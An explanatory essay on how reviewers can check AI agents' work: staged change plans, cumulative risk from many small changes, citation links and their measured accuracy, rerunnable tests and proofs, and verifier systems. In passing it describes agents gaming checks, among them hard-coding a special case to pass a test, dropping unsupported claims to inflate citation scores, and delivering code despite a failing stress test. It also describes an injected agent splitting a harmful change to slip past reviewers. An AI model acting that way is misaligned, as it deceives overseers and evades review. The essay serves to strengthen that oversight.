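*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) advises maintainers to break agents' work into smaller tasks, although in its own models the attributes of whoever submitted a change dominated the outcome. The advice is easy to follow for duplicates, which come in separate pairs. It is harder when no part is any use alone. Suppose the billing program stores amounts as decimal fractions of a euro, which can cause rounding errors, and the company wants whole cents. Changing everything at once would touch hundreds of places. An agent could instead submit a plan like this:

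1. Add a field for cents beside the old field. Nothing reads it yet.
2. Write every new amount to both fields.
3. Fill in the new field for old records and list any record where the two disagree.
4. Switch the invoices to the new field.
5. Switch the tax forms.
6. Switch the reports.
7. Delete the old field.

The program works after every step, and the company can go back to the old field at any point before the last step. Each step is small enough to review alone. The reviewer first approves the plan, which is itself a proposal and includes claims about which parts of the program use the amounts and how to undo each step. Rejecting a one-page plan wastes far less work than rejecting the seventh change. Each step still needs its own approval, and the reviewer needs to be able to reopen the plan. If step 3 turns up thousands of records that disagree, for example, the plan may be wrong.

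Each step builds on the one before, so if the agent prepares all seven at once and the reviewer returns the second, the agent has to revise the five after it and collect their evidence again. If each step has an 80% chance of passing without changes, the chance that all seven do is only 21%. The agent can avoid this rework by waiting for each decision before preparing the next step, but if the reviewer looks once a day, the seven steps take seven working days.

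A sequence can also stop halfway. If the team loses interest after step 5, the program is worse off than before the work began, because it keeps two fields for the same amount and some parts read one while others read the other. The team could have the gate reject a new plan while an old one is unfinished, much as GitHub's Large File Simplifier waits until its earlier issue closes.

Rootly divides the release instead of the code. According to InfoQ, it puts every significant feature behind a feature flag, a switch that is off when the code goes live. The company turns the feature on for its own team, then for a handful of customers, then for 10% and then for everyone. This works well for a new screen, which someone can switch off again, but it helps less with deleting a field or a duplicate function. The rollout also catches a fault only if someone notices it.

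### When harmless changes add up

A reviewer who approves a hundred small changes individually has not approved their combined effect. If each change has an independent 2% chance of containing a harm that review misses, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 1% each, the chance is still about 63%. At the 2% rate, a random recheck of ten of the hundred changes would include a harmful one only about 18% of the time.

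A long series of changes isn't necessarily safe just because each change is. Combining the same hundred parts into one large proposal would carry the same 87% risk, and small changes are easier to trace and undo. The harms also may not be independent. If an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, a series with no harm is more likely than the formula suggests, but a mistake that does occur will occur many times.

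Some harms arise only when several changes are combined. For example, one proposal might record full customer requests to help with debugging, another might let support staff read those records, and a third might add card numbers to the requests. Each has a sensible purpose and may go to a different reviewer, but together they expose card numbers to the whole support team. An agent acting on instructions hidden in a web page could deliberately split a harmful change this way.

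Other harms are too small to notice at each step. If a hundred changes each make a page 1% slower, the page ends up 2.7 times as slow. A program's structure can decay in the same way when each new function goes wherever is convenient. Reviewers aren't good at catching this even in code written by people. In a study that Farrag cites, developers discussed the effect on architecture in only about a third of the changes that significantly altered it.

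Proposals that are open at the same time can also interfere with each other. Suppose one agent finds that `price_to_text` and `format_price` do the same thing and proposes deleting the first. Another agent also notices this and proposes deleting the second. Each proposal redirects calls to the function it keeps and passes its tests. Both can merge without a conflict, and then neither function exists and every invoice fails.

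Thirty open proposals make 435 pairs that could interfere, and reviewers don't check them pair by pair. Of the 562 rejections that Ehsani and colleagues classified, 142 were for duplicating work in another pull request. Small size does help with conflicts that software can detect, since *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were more prone to these conflicts when they changed more lines. But a team that replaces one large pull request with ten small ones also has more open at once, and so more pairs that could interfere.

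### Checking the whole

The best remedy for proposals that collide is a merge queue, which tests each change together with everything ahead of it. With the two deletions, the tests would fail on whichever came second, as long as some test produces an invoice. But a queue slows merging. If the tests take twenty minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, at most 72 changes can be merged in a day. Testing ten together is faster, but when a batch fails, someone or something has to find out which change caused it.

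Catching a gradual slowdown requires a fixed baseline. A test that compares each version with the previous one would pass every 1% slowdown. If it instead compares each version with the one from the start of the quarter and allows a 10% slowdown in total, it stops a series of 1% slowdowns at the tenth change. The team then has to work out which slowdowns were worth accepting, and the author of the tenth change is blamed for the earlier nine as well. Such a test also covers only what somebody thought to measure, and that wouldn't have included who can read card numbers.

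A person also has to review the accumulated result of these small changes, perhaps once a month. A hundred changes of fifteen lines come to 1,500 lines, so rereading everything would bring back the large review that small proposals were supposed to avoid. It takes less time to check a short list of questions: who can now read which data, what outside software the program depends on, and which parts have grown most. The reviewer needs to know the system well enough to recognise a bad answer, and needs the authority to undo changes that colleagues approved weeks earlier. Other work may depend on those changes by then, so undoing even a small one can require a large change.

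## Linking each claim to its source

Even a short proposal takes a long time to review if the reviewer has to find the evidence for every claim. An evidence link leads from a claim to the exact passage, log line or test result that should support it. If the link is correct, the reviewer only has to compare the claim with that evidence.

Suppose a company asks an agent whether it can keep buying a pump, the P2, from one of its suppliers. The agent's draft might read: "The P2 has a safety certificate for indoor use, valid until March 2027, and no country has recalled it. The supplier passed this year's inspection."

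### From a draft to checked claims

The agent or a separate program first splits the draft into claims. This draft contains four, about the certificate, its expiry date, recalls and the inspection. If the first sentence were not split, a link at its end might support only the expiry date but appear to support the whole sentence.

Splitting can change the meaning. If the program shortened the first claim to "the P2 has a safety certificate", the claim would still pass every later check, and a company that wanted a pump for an open yard would buy the wrong one. Words such as "if", "only" and "up to" are easy to lose, and so are connections between claims. For example, evidence that sales fell and that the price rose doesn't show that sales fell because the price rose. The connection therefore has to become a claim too, and the original wording should stay beside the pieces.

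Next, the agent attaches the evidence for each claim. If a link leads to a forty-page document, the reviewer still has to find the relevant passage. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark, ALCE, that divides sources into 100-word passages because people can verify these more easily than whole pages. For a test result, the link should lead to the line in the log and identify the version of the code that produced the result.

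Web pages also change. If the supplier rewrites its page after the agent's visit, a reviewer who follows the link can't tell whether the agent misread the old text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking claims against the pages stored in the agent's log, which also avoids trouble with paywalls and pages that load differently each time. But a stored page can be out of date. If the issuer withdrew the certificate yesterday, the stored copy would still show it as valid. For a claim about the present, software should fetch the live page again when the reviewer opens the proposal and flag any difference.

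Ordinary software can then confirm that the source exists and contains the quoted words. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats a source that doesn't exist as a separate failure from one that doesn't support its claim. Comparing each cited URL with the log of pages the agent opened is enough to catch invented URLs.

Two early systems checked quotations while the model was working. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a language model a text-only browser with a command for quoting. The software stored a quotation, along with the page's title and domain, only if it found the words on the current page. GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), could not misquote because, once the model began a quotation, the software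 let it produce only words that continued an exact passage from a retrieved document. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its initial training.

An exact quotation can still mislead if the sentence before it changes its meaning. Hirsch and colleagues tested extracts that two research agents had taken from web pages, and found that 3.8% of one agent's extracts and 6.4% of the other's lacked necessary context.

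A person or a program therefore has to judge whether the source supports the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had graders ask whether a reader would agree with the claim if it began "according to" the cited pages. A page about the P2's certificate might pass a relevance check but fail this test, because the page makes the expiry date conditional on a yearly inspection.

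People apply this test slowly, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 sentences, and it chose the same label, out of six, 76% of the time. A yes-or-no question might produce more agreement, but any judge will approve some unsupported claims and reject some supported ones. If 20 of 100 claims lack support, a judge that catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest will flag 24 claims, 8 of them supported, and approve 4 unsupported ones.

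Finally, the agent removes, weakens or flags each claim that failed:

| Claim in the draft | What the linked page contains | Claim in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The P2 has a safety certificate for indoor use | A certificate for the P2, indoor use only | Unchanged |
| The certificate is valid until March 2027 | The same date, on condition of a yearly inspection | Valid until March 2027 if the supplier passes its yearly inspections |
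| No country has recalled the P2 | A search of the EU's recall database, with no results | The EU's database listed no recall on 1 December |
| The supplier passed this year's inspection | An announcement that the inspection would take place in September | Removed, and listed as not checked |

The last row matters most to the company. If the agent had deleted the claim, the proposal would have looked cleaner, but the reviewer might not have noticed that nobody knew the inspection result.

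In *Experiments in Agentic AI, Part III*, the developer Alex Harvey describes a small pipeline in which language models write about the Beatles' lyrics from a list of evidence items, each with a quotation and a song title. Harvey first used one model to review and rewrite the draft, but it would criticise a passage and then leave it in. Harvey therefore split the job between a validator, which removes unsupported text and lists what it removed, and an editor, which may only improve the style. In the published run, the validator removed two quotations from "Baby's in Black" that the draft had attributed to "Julia".

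The validator also missed two similar errors in the final text, which attributes two lines from "Yer Blues" to "For No One". It compared the draft with evidence items that another model had extracted, so it would have missed any mistake already in those items. A plain text search of the stored lyrics of "For No One" would have caught both errors.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues introduced two measures for this kind of linking. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their links, and citation precision is the share of links that support their claim. Suppose a proposal makes ten claims. Eight of them have one link each, and six of those links support their claim. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

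Of the four claims that fail, two have no link, which a reviewer can see at a glance. The other two are more dangerous because they look just like the six good ones until someone opens their links. Deleting all four would raise both scores to 100% without the agent finding anything new.

A claim can link to several passages. If *C* is the set of passages that a claim *s* links to, then φ(*C*, *s*) is 1 if those passages together support the claim, and otherwise 0. In ALCE, recall for *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and otherwise 0. A link *c* counts towards precision if its claim has a recall of 1 and *c* is not superfluous. A link is superfluous if it doesn't support the claim alone (φ({*c*}, *s*) = 0) but the other links together do (φ(*C* ∖ {*c*}, *s*) = 1).

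Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with a link to one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so recall is 100% and both links count toward precision. If the agent leaves out the page on cholesterol, recall falls to 0% and the remaining link no longer counts. If the sentence were split into two claims, that same link alone would give a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%.

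*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a looser standard. Its judge is instructed to accept a link as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so the single page on heart health would count towards precision even for the unsplit sentence. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each paper defines precision.

Liu and colleagues had people grade the answers that four generative search engines gave to 1,450 queries. On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%. The engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate links, with a correlation of −0.96, though this compares only four products. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because an engine that copies sentences from a page gets accurate links, but the copied sentences may not answer the question. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a system could get nearly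 perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer. Teams that reward agents for citation scores therefore also need to measure whether the answers are useful.

### What a supported claim establishes

A statement that passes all these checks may still be false, because the checks show only that it appears in a source. When Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, its answer, drawn from an unreliable website, was that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Both teams had people grade answers against quotations because it is easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to trust the source.

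A link also doesn't show that the agent relied on the source. GopherCite writes its answer first and the quotation second:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The first factor doesn't depend on the quotation, so the quotation can't have led to the answer, although the documents may have. Menick and colleagues don't try to guarantee that the quotation explains why the model gave its answer. WebGPT works in the opposite order. It collects quotations while browsing, then writes its answer from the question and those quotations. Even so, the model may rely on something it learned in training instead of the quotation it cites. One could test for this by removing the quotation, or changing a number in it, and seeing whether the answer changes.

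For many proposals, it hardly matters whether the agent relied on the source it cites. A company can buy a pump if its certificate is valid, whatever first led the agent to recommend it. Reliance matters when the claim is about the agent's method, for example that it chose the supplier by comparing prices. It also matters when an agent settles on a conclusion and then looks only for pages that support it, because the selection may be misleading even if every link is accurate.

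### Links added after the answer

Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of late linking. They had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used a search program to attach the most similar passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read five passages and cited them as it wrote. The answers were almost equally correct, with scores of 38.3 and 40.4. A passage on the same subject can closely resemble a sentence without containing the fact that the sentence states.

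Adding citations after writing works much better when the model has read the sources before it writes. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which the large model Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations. The researchers removed the citations and had a much smaller model, trained for the task, add new ones. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, but precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. Answers by another large model, Mixtral-8x22B, showed the same pattern. A separate linking step may therefore suit a team that would rather see a missing link than a wrong one. An agent that wrote from memory should search again for each claim and be ready to drop the claim if it finds no support.

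### How often research agents' links hold up

Most of the recent measurements come from research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) introduced a set of difficult research questions that several later studies reuse. The agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 111 supported citations per report on these questions, the most of any system compared, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's agent. A reviewer who spent two minutes checking each of those 111 citations would need almost four hours.

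A link can work even when the page it leads to doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link in the main comparison worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right subject, but only 47.7% supported the claim.

| Study | Sample | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 100 research tasks | A language model | Citation accuracy from 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
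| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 questions | A language model; people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments | 39–77% of cited claims supported for the leading models, 24–51% for three open models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source agents, 20 questions | GPT-5 mini, whose error labels the team compared with people's on 50 sentences | Citation recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% |

The accuracy range in the first row comes from the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which also describes DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. The best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality.

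These figures are hard to compare. Recall counts claims without a link as failures, whereas the other two measures look only at claims that have one. The study by Onweller and colleagues shares some questions with *DeepResearch Bench*, yet the newer models in the later study generally did worse, so the method of counting probably explains part of the gap. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the agent may have meant it for only the last one. They also marked a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. A form that gives each claim its own link would remove the doubt about which sentences a citation covers.

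All these studies used models that have since been replaced, and current agents may do better. They also measured long reports, which may be harder to link correctly than a proposal with three claims. Onweller and colleagues found some evidence for this when they varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as relevant. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Agents that search more may also attempt more specific claims, which are harder to support. Both explanations are reasons to give an agent a narrow question.

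A claim with a missing or faulty link may still come from material the agent received. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through the several models that make up each agent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent with the highest recall, only about 31% of the errors in the final reports were inventions. In the rest, the responsible model had received the information, but the citations were missing or incomplete. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, about 95% of the errors were inventions, and the agent often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real page that didn't contain it.

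Links were also less reliable when a model combined several documents. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had the 3.8% error rate mentioned above, but its summaries of all the pages found by one search had errors in 62% of the sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the report-writing model the original extracts instead of another model's notes. Across 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the model not to use information without citations raised recall by about as much. With standard errors of around four percentage points, the gains in recall could be due to chance, but both changes take little effort.

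### Kosmos and the accuracy of linked statements

Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from the company Edison Scientific, links its claims to data analyses as well as to papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code in a run of up to 12 hours. Each statement in its reports cites either a publication or a notebook, which is a document containing the code and results of an analysis.

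To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues had expert scientists judge 102 statements from three reports. The experts were not supposed to open the links. They repeated analyses or searched the literature themselves, so the test measured whether independent checks supported the statements, not whether the links did. The experts accepted 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages for each type correspond to 47 of 55 statements from data analysis (85.5%), 23 of 28 from the literature (82.1%) and 11 of 19 that interpreted or combined findings (57.9%).

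The last figure is uncertain because the sample is so small. Even if the 19 statements were a random selection, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 77%. For these statements, the experts also assumed the underlying findings were correct and judged only whether the inference was reasonable. Still, a lower rate is to be expected, because an interpretation adds a connection that may not appear in any of the sources. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos's claims tend to be too strong.

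Two of the rejected statements show problems that links may not reveal. In one, the agent reported a strong correlation in a group of mice, but the expert suspected that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the animals. If so, the linked notebook would have contained code that did produce the correlation, and a reviewer who checked only whether the source supported the claim would have accepted a false one. In the other, the agent claimed that the molecule carnosine has a specialised role at cell membranes, where it binds metals and neutralises certain reactive substances. The expert agreed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for the rest. If the agent had split the statement into separate claims, a reviewer could have kept the part that was right.

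A Kosmos report is far larger than a small proposal. It contains three or four narratives with about 25 claims each, so at the measured accuracy, 15 to 21 claims per report would be wrong. A reader can use the links to check any claim, but they don't show which claims need checking.

### TAIR and evidence for a whole answer

A list of individually supported claims doesn't show how they combine into a conclusion. Bowers and Ludäscher address this in TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), the framework behind the earlier prime number example. TAIR requires a system to return a triple (*Q*, *A*, *E*), made up of the question, the answer and an evidence structure that an expert or an outside tool can check without trusting the model. The right structure depends on the field and the user. A mathematical question may call for a formal proof, and a legal question for a map of the arguments on each side.

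The legal example is a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its booking website without intending to stay there. Before asking for a map of the arguments, the user had the model quote passages from both sides' written arguments to show that two of their positions really conflicted. The model then extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages, with 52 links where one argument attacks another and 40 where one supports another. A reader can use the map to trace each argument to its source and see where the sides disagree, but it doesn't show which side is right.

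In the full TAIR design, language models would propose suitable kinds of evidence, choose one, build the answer and its evidence, score the result and look for gaps. The user could then accept the answer, reject it or check it with other software. Bowers and Ludäscher call their work a vision paper and leave implementation and evaluation for later, so they have not measured whether TAIR saves reviewers time or helps them catch errors.

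Their example also includes a program that the model wrote, at the user's request, to verify the map. The program confirms that all 92 links connect arguments that exist. It also prints a message saying that the arguments are in a possible chronological order, but it prints this whatever the order, because the code never compares their dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite curious readers to inspect the code and decide whether they can trust it, but a reviewer who saw only the success message would have no reason to do so.

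## Evidence that a machine can check

An agent can report that all tests passed without giving any evidence. The reviewer doesn't have to rely on that report if the proposal includes something their own software can run again, such as a test, an input or a formal proof. The software should run it in a clean environment that the agent can't edit, on the exact version of the work that the reviewer would accept. A rerun tests the work directly, whereas an evidence link only lets the reviewer check that a source supports a claim. Rerunning also makes it harder for an agent to show only the run that went well.

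### From a passing test to a proof

A test passes when part of a program gives the expected result for the test's inputs. But the test may have nothing to do with the change and might pass without it. A person still has to judge whether the test covers what the change affects and whether the expected result is right.

A test that fails before the change and passes after it is stronger evidence. Suppose invoices show 1,234.50 euros as "1234.5". An agent that repairs this can supply a test that expects "1,234.50", and the reviewer's software can run it on the old and new code. The two results show that the fault existed and that the change removed it for this amount. But an agent could get the same results by adding a special case for that amount, so the reviewer has to judge whether the repair is general. Anthropic, which makes Claude, advises that an agent repairing a security flaw check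 that the flaw is gone and that the program's other tests still pass. It treats these checks as the minimum for a plausible repair, and recommends that maintainers examine the code as closely as they would any outsider's.

Some tests also fail at random, for example because a server responds slowly. If a test fails at random in one run out of ten, it will fail before a useless change and pass after it 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). Requiring three failures on the old version and three passes on the new one reduces this to about 0.07%.

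An input that reproduces a suspected fault proves that the behaviour occurs, however the agent found it. A reviewer still has to decide whether the behaviour is a fault, how much harm it could do and who could trigger it.

A formal proof can cover every input. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and proofs about programs, a small trusted program checks each step of a proof. The reviewer can skip the proof but needs to read the statement it proves and the definitions that statement uses. An agent might prove that `price_to_text` and `format_price` agree for every amount, with "amount" defined as a whole number of cents. The proof would be correct but wouldn't cover fractions of a cent. Someone also has to confirm that the functions in the proof behave like the ones the company runs.

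Even an important theorem can differ from the one people wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes prize problem concerns the equations without such a force, and that mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier.

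The written explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0, instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot used the right factors when it was asked to put the argument into Lean, so Lean accepted the proof even though the user's written explanation was still wrong.

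Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for a reviewer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

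### Checking the three claims

For the duplicated function, the evidence in the original proposal can be made stronger without a formal proof:

| Claim | Original evidence | Stronger check | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both functions give the same results | Matching outputs for 500 past invoice amounts | Compare them on every whole-cent amount from −€100,000 to €100,000 | Whether larger amounts or fractions of a cent ever occur |
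| Nothing else uses the copy | A search of the program's text | Record every call to the copy for a month before deleting it | Whether anything uses it less than once a month, such as a yearly tax report |
| The program's tests pass | The log of the test run | Put a mistake into `format_price` and confirm that a test fails | Whether the tests cover the invoices that matter |

The comparison checks all 20,000,001 amounts in its range, which takes about twenty seconds at a million comparisons a second. It doesn't settle the uncertainty the agent listed about amounts with more than two decimal places. If one function rounds halves up and the other rounds them to the nearest even digit, €0.125 becomes €0.13 in the first and €0.12 in the second. The agent should look for such an amount before it submits anything.

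Recording calls catches those that the text search misses because the program assembles the function names while running. It also delays the deletion by a month and requires its own small proposal. A test that fails before the change and passes after it doesn't apply here, because removing a duplicate should not change the program's behaviour. None of these checks can show whether the two functions match only by coincidence and should stay separate.

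### Meta's test filters

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes TestGen-LLM, an early tool that wrote additional tests for existing code and checked them automatically. Each candidate test had to build, then pass on repeated runs, then increase coverage. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the candidates built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage, so the checks removed three quarters of the candidates before engineers had to look at them. At company events where engineers reviewed the tool's suggestions, they accepted 73% for use.

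These filters require a test to pass on the existing code, so they can accept tests that expect faulty behaviour. If `format_price` drops the minus sign from refunds, a test that expects no minus sign will pass every filter, then fail when someone fixes the bug.

Meta's later tool, described in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), replaced coverage with a more demanding target. It inserts the kind of fault that engineers worry about, such as a leak of private data, and looks for a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. The tool produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). Software had established that the tests caught the faults, but engineers had to decide whether those faults mattered. They again accepted 73% of the tests, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

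### Reproducible faults in Firefox

In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for security flaws. One researcher confirmed the first flaw on a separate machine, and two colleagues confirmed it again before the team sent it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send them all in bulk without checking each one first. Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, which included 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

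Mozilla could accept unchecked reports because it could run their inputs itself. Its engineers told InfoQ (2026) that most AI-generated bug reports are garbage, but that they could quickly verify and reproduce these reports. According to Anthropic, the Firefox team valued the reports' minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaws and candidate repairs. Without such evidence, dismissing a false report takes much longer than the seconds needed to produce it. The software project cURL stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January, which SC Media attributes to the burden of AI-generated reports.

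Mozilla then built its own system, in which models have to create and run a test case for each suspected flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this step with filtering out speculation that nobody can reproduce. Some flaws let an attacker who controls one web page's process break into the rest of the browser. To demonstrate such a flaw, the model may alter Firefox's code, but only code that runs inside the process the attacker is assumed to control. Otherwise, the model could create the flaw it claimed to have found.

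Mozilla also saves time by generally not building a working attack to find out whether a flaw is exploitable. If a standard tool reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone with enough effort could exploit the flaw and rates it as high severity. This gives some harmless faults too much priority, but it spares the team a long investigation of each flaw.

In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla says the work involved long days over several months and that every bug needed care to fix properly.

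### Why faults wait for repairs

A test case that crashes a program shows that something is wrong, and sometimes where. A maintainer still has to find the cause, check whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere and choose a repair that doesn't break anything users rely on. The maintainer then has to test the repair on every supported version, release it and announce it in a way that doesn't help attackers before users have updated. An agent can draft the repair, but someone has to review the draft too.

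Unlike Mozilla, many open-source projects have no paid staff for this work. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. It also lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

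The ledger probably makes repairs look rarer than they are. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic counted 629 of 5,087 flaws as patched by 30 November. Such a large increase in four weeks suggests that the earlier figure had missed some repairs, but about seven in eight flaws still had no confirmed patch.

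Even more findings are waiting for review before they reach a maintainer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November, and that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. The reviewed candidates weren't picked at random, so that rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The service scans projects that sign up, and VulnCheck argues that this shifts the validation to maintainers. cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A maintainer can rerun the test case, see the crash and still conclude that no attacker could exploit it.

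### Turning a task into obligations

Many tasks come without a suitable check. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out what to check from the task itself. One language model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another turns each claim into obligations, conditions that together should guarantee it. When it writes the obligations for the final result, this second model is given the task and a description of the starting files but not the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce its goal to "the provided tests pass".

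A critic then looks for a case in which every obligation holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but an obligation fails. For the duplicated function, the obligations might be that the copy is gone, that both calls go to `format_price` and that the 500 past amounts come out the same. The change could satisfy all three and still format an invoice for €0.125 incorrectly, so the list needs another condition.

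Three more models propose a way to check each obligation, run the check and review the evidence. Ordinary software computes the verdict, and a check that crashed or couldn't run never counts as a pass. The system also separates evidence in the agent's log from evidence in the delivered files, and a result that rests on the log alone stays unverified. The system produces a certificate that lists the claims, the obligations and the evidence for each, which a person can inspect and rerun.

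Sun and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each of 89 tasks, the system had to pick a successful run from five attempts. It succeeded on 80, compared with 74 for a method in which the same model only scored the record of each run. The best published version of the scoring method, which uses a different model, reached about 78. No method could have exceeded 86, because on three tasks all five runs failed.

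The system helped more when it sent refuted claims back to an agent that was still working:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (security flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The two versions had different results on 39 tasks, and the one with the verifier solved 30 of those. Each version tried each task only once, so luck may account for part of the difference. The verifier also made the work take about ten times as long. An agent without it might also have improved if given the same time for more attempts, but Sun and colleagues leave that comparison for later. In the selection test, the agent's original run took about three minutes and certifying it took tens of minutes. That may be acceptable for a proposal that waits overnight for a reviewer, but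 it is a lot of computing for a fourteen-line change.

In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier caught a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, a vector that the matrix stretches without changing its direction. The benchmark's two correctness tests use the same random seed, so they try only one matrix of each size, and a faulty program passed both. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix, with one entry near 10²³ and another near one, for which rounding erased part of the answer. Two numbers that should have been equal came out as 0.53 and 0. The agent that delivered the program had done so even though its own stress test reported a failure of this kind. Anyone can rerun the failing input, but a potential user would have to decide whether such lopsided matrices occur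 in their work.

The system made six wrong selections. In two, it certified a failed run because it had compared the agent's result with files that the agent had changed. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read the task too literally. One task named three code libraries that a program could use, and the system objected that the program had also loaded a standard component of the programming language. In the remaining two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. A stronger model in the same roles corrected some errors but repeated both the circular comparison and the literal reading. The certificate lists each obligation, so a reviewer who reads the obligations as well as the verdict can spot such errors.

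### Rejecting wrong answers without losing right ones

Sometimes an agent produces far more candidate solutions than experts can read, and no program can test them, as with proofs written in ordinary language. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for these cases called OSVerify. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the share of right solutions it rejects below a set limit, such as 5%. The limit is needed because right solutions to hard problems are rare, so a filter that rejected everything would be accurate most of the time but leave experts nothing to review.

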